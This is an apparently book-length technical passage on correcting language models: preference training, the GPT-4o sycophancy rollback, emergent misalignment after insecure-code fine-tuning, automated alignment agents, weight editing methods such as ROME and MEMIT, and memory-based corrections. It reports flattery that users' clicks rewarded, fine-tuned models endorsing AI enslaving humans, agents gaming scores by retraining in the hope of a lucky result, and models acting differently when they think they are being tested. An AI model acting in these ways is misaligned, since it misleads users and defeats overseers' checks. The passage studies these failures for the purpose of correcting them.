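DPO recomputes the gradients during training but normally reuses the same answers, which people compared before training began. The Pong result suggests that this could be a weakness. DPO still did well in Rafailov and colleagues' tests, which used models of up to six billion parameters. GPT-4, used as the judge, chose DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. The lead is modest, since two people agreed on only 65% of these comparisons, but DPO was also much simpler to run.

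Fine-tuning only on the preferred summaries brought no significant improvement, so the rejected ones seem to have been essential. In relevance feedback, by contrast, negative marks added little. Rejected summaries probably helped more because each covers the same post as the preferred one and resembles it in most ways, so subtracting it removes what the two have in common.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls even more. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody has compared.

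### When users reward flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

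The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

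For example, suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while the click signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If clicks count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.50. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.55. A KL penalty would limit how far the model moves towards flattery but would not change the direction.

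Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The user test was hardly independent of the training, since it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. OpenAI's goal was clear, since its rules explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

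OpenAI's quickest remedy was to rewrite the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which it did late on the Sunday after the release. Restoring the earlier weights took about another day. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first. These changes affect how OpenAI checks a model but don't settle how much a click should count in training.

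### Narrow examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can also change unrelated behaviour. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the best-known case, which came to light in February 2025. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without warning of it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, recommending violence and claiming that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call the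 effect emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues ran control experiments to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code also didn't have this effect when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. Because the code was identical in that case, they suggest that the intention the answers seem to express matters more than the code itself. The effect also appeared in a model that had received no alignment training, so it doesn't depend on such training.

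The side effect can be easy to miss. It was stronger when the test questions were formatted like the training examples, and asking for answers as Python code revealed it in models that had seemed unaffected. Betley and colleagues examined one model every ten training steps and found no clear way to keep the skill and avoid the misalignment by stopping training early.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored aligned behaviour in misaligned models by fine-tuning them on only a few hundred benign samples. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that retraining on ordinary instructions also sharply reduced the rate of misaligned answers, however long the harmful training had lasted. The same experiments showed that further training can quickly erase the effect of alignment training.

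Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) cast doubt on the speed of the recovery. They reproduced emergent misalignment and put models through repeated cycles of harmful and benign training. Once they controlled for response length between the datasets, the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared. Good examples may still work, but a test of how few are needed has to use answers of similar length in both datasets.

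It is also uncertain how often this would happen with corrections from real users, because most of the experiments used examples written at least partly by language models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that human-written web documents did not reliably produce the effect, but question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated from the same content did. They could also raise or lower misalignment by steering along directions in the activations.

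### Automated researchers and ten failures

Chen and colleagues asked in August 2026 whether AI agents could find training methods that correct a known fault without causing new ones. People chose ten faults and the benchmarks that measure them:

- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise)
- prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes)
- power seeking
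- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

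The score is the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes. If a model starts at 0.6 and training raises it to 0.9, the method has closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks per fault with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left any one benchmark unimproved.

On all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the fault in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that generates new conversations to provoke bad behaviour. Methods generalised only when the agents had optimised them for several benchmarks.

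Most of the agents' methods were familiar. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Almost three-quarters of all methods used text that the target model had written. So the standard methods worked for these faults without a better model to imitate, as long as someone could test many variants against good measurements.

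The comparison with human researchers is less informative. Anthropic reports that the best automated method closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human ideas. But the 28 researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their proposals, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

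All ten of the best methods also lowered scores for following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check for side effects missed this because it used too few questions to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Another monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had retrained the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods that the study reports.

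In a separate test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution used around 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so this result lacks the independent check of the main experiments. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model more likely to recognise a test. However, a model that behaves differently when it believes it is being trained or tested can pass such checks and still misbehave in use, so passing them is limited evidence that a correction worked. They also did not test whether the corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

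## Rewriting single facts in the weights, from 2020

A user who tells the email assistant that the office has moved from Leeds to York wants one answer to change. Preference training is poorly suited to this because it takes thousands of comparisons and shifts the model's behaviour in general. Around 2020, researchers began work on model editing, which changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question, however someone phrases it, and answers everything else as before.

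The obvious method is to fine-tune the model on the single corrected example. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that this tends to overfit. The model may learn the new answer only for the exact wording of the example, or start giving it to other questions too. Also training on the original data protects the other answers better, but the model still handles paraphrases of the example poorly, and the designer has to keep all that data. In 2020, Sinitsin and colleagues proposed training the model beforehand so that ordinary fine-tuning on one example would produce a good edit. This worked but needed too much computation for very large models.

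Mitchell and colleagues judge an edit by its reliability, generality and locality. An edit is reliable if the assistant answers "York" to "Where is our office?", general if it also answers "York" to "Which city is the office in?", and local if the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on unrelated questions stays small. Other papers call these tests efficacy, generalization and specificity, and score them in different ways. Some count an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one, which is much easier to achieve than getting the model to write the new answer.

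### Learning to edit the gradient

Mitchell and colleagues' method, MEND, alters the fine-tuning gradient. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector $u$ by the matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For one token (a word or piece of a word), the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta u^{\top}$, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\delta_i u_j$. Every row is a multiple of $u$, so the matrix has rank one.

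MEND trains small editor networks that take $u$ and $\delta$ and return altered versions, $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. The edit is

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^{\top},$$

summed over the tokens, with a learned step size $\alpha$. Working with the two vectors keeps the editors small. If each has 10,000 entries, an editor takes in 20,000 numbers, whereas the full gradient has 100 million.

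At first the editors return their input unchanged, so MEND begins as an ordinary fine-tuning step. During training, the program makes a practice edit, then checks whether the edited model answers a paraphrase correctly and whether its predictions for an unrelated question have changed. It then adjusts the editors to improve both results. Training takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than ten billion parameters, and afterwards each correction needs only one step. But the designer has to supply practice edits of the right kind in advance.

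### A layer as a store of keys and values

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) needs no practice edits. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, partly to test an idea about where language models store facts. A transformer block has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately using two weight matrices. Meng and colleagues treat the output of the first matrix, after the non-linear function, as a key $k$, which the second matrix, $W$, turns into a value $v=Wk$. If the key stands for "Space Needle", the value should contain facts about the Space Needle.

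They chose the layer by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and records all the activations. The second adds noise to the subject's name, and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". The third keeps the noise but restores one recorded activation. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation helped the model recall the fact.

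Across 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. ROME therefore edits the second feed-forward matrix in one middle layer.

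To store a new value $v_*$ under the key $k_*$, it looks for a matrix $\hat W$ that disturbs the existing keys $K$ and values $V$ as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat WK-V\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat Wk_*=v_*.$$

The solution adds a rank-one matrix to the old weights:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},\qquad C=KK^{\top}.$$

Nobody has a list of the keys a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from the keys that Wikipedia text produces.

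Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs that returns its input unchanged, so $W$ is the identity matrix. The key $(1,0)$ occurs four times as often as $(0,1)$, which makes $C$ a matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The edit should make the key $(1,1)$ return $(1,3)$ instead of $(1,1)$. The error is $(0,2)$, $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(0.25,1)$, and the denominator is 1.25, so

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

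The key $(1,1)$ now returns $(1,3)$. The value for the common key has changed by 0.4 and the value for the rare key by 1.6.

An ordinary gradient step on half the squared error would add a multiple of $(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}$. With a learning rate of 0.5, this step would also reach $(1,3)$ exactly, but it would change the values for both keys by 1. ROME's update is similar, but $C^{-1}$ turns it away from the directions that stored keys use most.

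The formula still needs a $v_*$, which cannot be found by averaging examples. ROME finds it by gradient descent through the later, non-linear layers, with the weights held fixed. It searches for an output vector for the layer that would make the rest of the network predict the new answer, and it penalises vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a". A single addition to the layer's weights then makes the layer output $v_*$.

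### Results on false facts

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". False statements make a harder test because the model initially assigns them a low probability. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. The right answer is the new one for the edited statement and its paraphrases, and the old one for similar subjects, such as other physicists.

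| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

All four methods could insert the statement, but only ROME did well on both of the other tests. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME and with fine-tuning with a limit. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, though they found it somewhat less fluent.

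### Thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. It drops the requirement that the new value be exact and minimises the total squared error on old and new facts together. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ the errors on them, the change is

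$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\big(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count, typically 15,000. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0=C$, the second entry of the new value reaches 2.11 instead of 3. In return, the value for the common key changes by only 0.22.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, it edits layers 3 to 8. It first uses gradient descent to find the activation that layer 8 should produce for each fact. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the missing amount, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The program recomputes the activations after each layer because changing one layer affects all the layers above it.

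After 10,000 edits with true facts, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, it scored only 21.0% on the edited questions and 0.9% on unrelated ones. Plain fine-tuning did better than ROME, scoring 69.6% and 24.1%.

Users' corrections arrive over months, so a batch of 10,000 is an unusual case. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to make repeated editing safer by restricting the directions an edit may use. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute a projection matrix $P$, which removes from any vector the directions those keys use. In place of $\Delta$, AlphaEdit adds

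$$RK_1^{\top}P\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I\big)^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_p$ are the keys of earlier edits, which the method is also designed to preserve. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes.

If all the preserved keys in the small example point along $(1,0)$, the projection reduces the key $(1,1)$ to $(0,1)$. Without the penalty, the edit then adds 2 to the lower right entry of $W$, so the edited key returns $(1,3)$ and the value for $(1,0)$ doesn't change. If the preserved keys pointed in every direction, the projection would allow no edit. In a real model they nearly do, so Fang and colleagues also allow edits in directions that the preserved keys barely use.

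After AlphaEdit made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On GPT-J, MEMIT already reached 98.6%, so there was little room for improvement. General language ability remained stable through 3,000 edits, while models edited with the older methods had largely lost it by 2,000. However, Llama's score on similar subjects, whose facts should have stayed the same, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee that existing facts are preserved covers only the sampled keys, and the key for a similar subject may well differ from all of them.

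### Consequences that do not follow

An edit changes an association in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This is because ROME takes the key from the subject's name. After the email assistant has been edited to say that the office is in York, the question "What do we have in York?" may never produce the edited key, since it doesn't contain the word "office". Meng and colleagues also warn that an edited model will guess plausible new details, which are likely to be false.

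Several facts about one subject can also interfere with each other. The office's city and phone number share a key, because the model reads "the office" before it reads which fact is requested. A second edit must therefore preserve the first fact in its new value. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces RoSE, a method for such cases, and tests whether the edited model follows instructions that involve the new facts. It reports an overall score of 67.3% on Llama 3.1 8B after 20 successive edits and 59.2% after 40. Other studies make far more edits, in the thousands, which suggests that the difficulty depends heavily on the facts and the test.

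Another objection concerns the choice of layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reported "surprising differences" between causal tracing and editing. The original ROME results already contained a small difference, since the strongest single activation in the tracing experiment was in layer 15 but edits generalised best in layer 18. Tracing finds activations that the model uses to recall a fact, whereas an edit only has to put a useful vector where later layers will use it. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit can work in any of several layers. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact. The success of an edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was originally in that layer.

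### Letting the model write its own answer

ROME and its rivals got their high scores on tests that gave the model a lot of help. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct questions they had answered wrongly, then asked the questions again under more realistic conditions. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

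The usual tests rely on teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks its prediction for each next token. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model is given "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer and give credit for partial matches. Yang and colleagues added ordinary task instructions, let the model write until it stopped on its own, and had another language model judge the result. The table shows success rates in per cent for Llama 2 7B Chat. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

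| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits in a row, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 |

The 38.5% average also includes GRACE and WISE, which store edits beside the model and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The four methods in the table average 52%, which is closer to 96% but still far below it.

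Much of the gap comes from what the model writes after the right answer. On Llama 3 8B, the judge accepted 78.3% of ROME's answers when they were cut off at the correct length, but 55.6% when the model stopped on its own. After a correct answer, edited models repeated a name over and over or went on to say something false, so a user would often still have received a bad reply.

Repeated editing did far more damage. After 1,000 single edits, ROME, MEMIT and MEND were useless on all the models tested. FT-M kept about half of its new answers on Llama 2, but its locality score was only 7.2%. MEMIT worked best when given all 1,000 facts in one batch, but still stayed below 30%. In a smaller experiment with five batches of 20 facts, each new batch made the model forget more of the earlier facts, and new facts became harder to insert.

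### Repeated editing in 2026

Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models they followed preferred the new answer in only 48 or 49% of cases, which is about what guessing would give, since the test compares two answers. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 97.8% and Llama 3 8B to 69.4%, but the other two had not. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

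Llama 3 8B also lost other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, and after about 5,000 edits the model became much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 but failed from the start on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because they arrange or rescale their feed-forward layers differently.

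Suresh and Hariharan also found that the models wrote incoherent text even after 2,000 edits, a problem the main scores had missed. Fixing a fault in the published text-generation code helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. The researchers couldn't determine whether another fault or the editing itself caused the incoherence.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, offer the most direct answer to the damage from repeated edits. Their starting point is that MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail within 2,000 edits when the facts arrive singly, but still work after 10,000 when they arrive as one batch. They derive an update that gives the same weights either way. In a slightly simplified form, it is

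$$W_{j+1}=W_j+\lambda\,(v_{j+1}-W_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1},\qquad A_{j+1}=A_j+\lambda\,k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^{\top}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much each new fact counts, and $A$ accumulates the preserved keys and the keys of all edits so far. The rule has the same form as Widrow-Hoff, with a matrix in place of the learning rate. For this loss, each edit produces the same weights that gradient descent would reach on all the facts together, so the order of the corrections doesn't matter.

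The method computes every target from the original model and then adds only what is still missing. If a fact needs a change of 2 at its key and earlier edits have already contributed 1.5 there, the update adds only the remaining 0.5. According to Liu and colleagues, methods such as AlphaEdit protect earlier keys but still compute the update for the full 2, so the excess builds up.

They prove upper limits on how large the weights can grow. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits. For methods that protect earlier keys, it rises with the logarithm of that number, and for the new update it does not rise at all. Although a logarithm grows slowly, the version of MEMIT that protects earlier keys still broke down at around 6,000 edits. The proof assumes that the errors stay below a fixed size, but near collapse they grow along with the weights.

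With the new update, Qwen3 8B gave the new answer to 91.3% of the edited CounterFact prompts after 10,000 single edits, and its MMLU score was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after 1,000 edits. But it answered only 49.0% of paraphrases correctly, and locality was 8.8%. Locality was already down to 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits, so most of the loss happened early. Results on another dataset, ZsRE, were better, with 84.5% on paraphrases and 37.2% on locality. The equivalence is exact for one layer, or for several layers with independent targets. MEMIT's usual way of spreading a change over layers breaks it, because each layer's edit alters the keys of the next.

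Others have also stabilised long sequences of edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, protect the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, and report that this largely preserves general ability through up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes the stability of two other editing methods over 20,000 edits to a normalisation step, without which they collapsed immediately. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, change only a sparse set of components linked to each fact, and report that the model kept its scores on MMLU and a mathematics test after 3,000 edits.

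Collapse after a few hundred or a few thousand edits is therefore no longer inevitable. It is less clear that the edited models are good to use. Liu, Liu and colleagues score their edits by the probability of the target answer, which doesn't show whether the model would write that answer and then stop. Yang and colleagues found that most methods fail at this.

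## Keeping corrections outside the weights, from 2022

In 2022, two research groups published ways to correct a language model without changing its weights. Both methods store corrections separately and retrieve them when they are relevant to a new request. Relevance feedback also leaves the underlying system unchanged, since Rocchio's formula changes only the query. But that change lasts for one search, while a stored correction can affect every later request.

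Suppose the user tells the email assistant, "The office is in York now, not Leeds." Such a system then has to do five things.

1. Recognise the remark as a correction and save it as a note.
2. Work out when the note applies, for example to all emails or only to those about meetings.
3. Find the note among all the others when somebody asks for directions.
4. Add the note to the model's context.
5. Replace the note if the office moves again, so that the model doesn't receive two addresses.

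The user can read the notes and delete one to undo a correction. Millions of people can also share one model while each keeps their own notes, though every step of the method can fail.

### Remarks on misunderstood questions

People often can't correct a model's answer because they don't know the right one. In *MemPrompt*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) therefore had GPT-3 state its interpretation of each question along with its answer. For "What word is similar to good?", GPT-3 wrote that the homophone of "good" is "wood". A user who wanted a synonym can see the mistake and explain that "similar to" refers to meaning. The program stores the question with this explanation.

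For each new question, the program looks for the most similar stored question. If the similarity is above a threshold, it adds the remark stored with that question to the prompt. The prompt also contains a few worked examples of questions with clarifications, to give GPT-3 a pattern to follow.

In tests with simulated users, GPT-3 interpreted 37% of questions about word relations correctly without the memory and 98% with it. Putting as many recent remarks as would fit into the prompt gave 80%, at about three times the cost. On scrambled words, the two methods scored about the same, at 90% and 91%, while GPT-3 alone scored 77%.

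Finding the right remark was harder for ethical questions. Filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party both involve lying to authority, but their descriptions share hardly any words. GPT-3 alone scored 34.4% on these questions. A standard search of the memory raised the score to 38.5%, and searching for a remark that another network had predicted would be useful raised it to 45.2%. Poor retrieval still contributed to about a third of the misunderstandings that Madaan and colleagues examined.

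The simulated users gave only honest remarks, and the memory served one user at a time. In a shared memory, someone could plant a harmful remark, or two people could give conflicting ones.

### A second model for corrected questions

A note in the context has no effect if the model doesn't use it. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, avoided this problem with SERAC, which sends corrected questions to a different model. A scope classifier $g(z,x)$ estimates the probability that a stored correction $z$ applies to the input $x$. If $z^*$ is the correction with the highest probability, the answer is

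$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}h(z^*,x)&\text{if } g(z^*,x)\ge 0.5,\\ f(x)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the original model, and $h$ is a small model trained to answer as if the correction were true. If the store contains "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", the question "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" should go to $h$. An unrelated question about submarines goes to $f$ and gets the same answer as before.

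The table gives results after ten simultaneous edits to T5, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. The test included questions whose answers follow only indirectly from an edit, and unrelated questions that closely resemble one.

| Method | Questions affected by an edit, % right | Unrelated questions, % of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32.1 | 10.9 |
| MEND | 47.8 | 25.5 |
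| Stored edit in T5's own context | 27.8 | 2.7 |
| SERAC | 91.3 | 2.8 |

The third method chose edits with the same classifier as SERAC, so its low score means T5 mostly failed to use the edits. T5's fine-tuning on ordinary questions probably gave it little practice with such notes, and newer models do better.

SERAC worked almost as well with 75 edits, while MEND failed almost completely. The order of the edits makes no difference because SERAC just adds each one to the list. One set of trained components also worked with several sizes of T5.

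Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier. It recognised 85.5% of the questions that an edit affected only indirectly, and the model $h$ answered almost all of them correctly when given the right edit. In a fact-checking test, the classifier left alone only 70.6% of the claims that resembled an edit but weren't affected by it. A classifier that represents each sentence as a single vector may barely distinguish a report of 105,000 deaths from one of 111,000. SERAC also uses one correction at a time, so it can't combine two that are relevant to the same question.

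### Preferences inferred from edits

Many users shorten a draft without saying why. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents PRELUDE, a framework in which the system must use the edits to infer a written description of what such a user wants. The paper's method, CIPHER, turns each new document into a vector and finds the five most similar earlier ones. A language model merges the preferences saved with those documents into one description, which goes into the prompt for the new draft.

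If the user then changes the draft substantially, the language model writes a description that would explain the edits, and CIPHER saves it. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER saves the description it has just used, because a language model asked to explain an almost unchanged draft would wrongly infer that the user has no preference.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 as both the assistant and a simulated user. The user's preferences depended on the source of the document, which the assistant didn't know. For example, emails to friends had to be short and informal, and reports to superiors had to be structured and respectful. The table shows the total number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced.

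| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Five similar past edits in the context | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 32% for summaries and 68% for emails. Computing the vectors differently raised the reduction for emails to 73% but lowered it for summaries. Using a single preference for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning. For summaries, CIPHER also used less than 40% as many tokens as the method that put past edits in the context, because a description of a preference is much shorter than a draft and its edited version.

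The gap to the true preference remains large. CIPHER's descriptions matched the right source's preference better than the other sources' preferences in only 48% of summaries and 47% of emails, compared with 20% and 25% by guessing. On summaries, its most common failure was explaining the edit poorly, often by missing the user's wish for brevity. Seven human judges preferred CIPHER's summaries to those based on past edits in 73.3% of comparisons, but they looked at only 15 pairs.

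### What assistants record

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes a ChatGPT tool that stores, updates and deletes notes about the user. In a sample of 7,051 updates, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) traced only 4.64% to a direct command from the user. ChatGPT made the rest automatically from ordinary conversation, so users can have notes that they have never checked.

*Decision Context* (2026) explains why corrections are hard to extract from conversation. People often correct the same behaviour several times, and only the latest version counts. They add conditions, such as "for enterprise clients", that the note has to preserve. They also rarely say how broadly a correction should apply, and colleagues may correct the same behaviour in different ways. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, doesn't store corrections that concern only the current task, to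 avoid making temporary instructions permanent.

### When a note goes out of date

After a correction, similarity search can rank the old note above the new one. A question about where the office is may resemble "The office is in Leeds" more closely than "We've moved to York". *Continuum Memory Architectures for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested 40 corrected facts and found that plain retrieval often returned the old version. A memory that also used each note's age did better in 38 cases.

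Some facts go out of date without anyone contradicting them. In an example from *STALE* (2026), a user who cycles to work mentions a leg injury. The user doesn't mention commuting, but the assistant should stop assuming that they will cycle tomorrow.

Asking the model to rewrite its own notes doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) had models read conversations one session at a time, keep notes of up to 300 characters, and then answer a question about a fact that had changed. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly with the conversations in its context, but 77% from its notes. In a smaller test of 25 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two sessions to 48. Allowing 24 times as much room for notes made no difference. Patel also cites OpenAI's report that its memory system updates outdated context correctly 75.1%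 of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024.

A mistaken claim can stay in an agent's notes after the user retracts it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that had saved such claims. In one agent system, retracting the claim in conversation reduced later failures only from 36.3% to 33.6%, while telling the agent to edit its notes reduced them to 30.3%. In a related test, about three-quarters of the claims were still in the notes after two such requests. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found retractions much more effective, but its users admitted their mistake in the same conversation that the system was storing. It may therefore matter whether the retraction comes before or after the system writes its note.

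### Notes with too little effect, or too much

Even when the right note is in the context, the model may not follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 19 tasks from cases in which coding agents had gone against a user's correction, such as a request to clean up temporary files. Averaged over six models, agents met 31.6% of the tasks' 29 preferences without notes and 42.5% with Mem0, a general memory system. They met 55.0% with every rule in the context and 54.0% with only the relevant rules, so retrieval wasn't the main obstacle. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to carry it out.

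The TellOnce system turns a user's correction into a written rule and a check on the agent's later work. It records the behaviour the user wants, with any conditions and exceptions, and compares this with existing rules. Simple rules are checked by code, while a language model judges compliance with rules that need interpretation. The system activates a check only if it gives the right result on generated examples where the rule is followed, broken or doesn't apply. If later work fails a check, the agent has to revise it. In the 19 tasks, rules with checks raised compliance to 70.1%.

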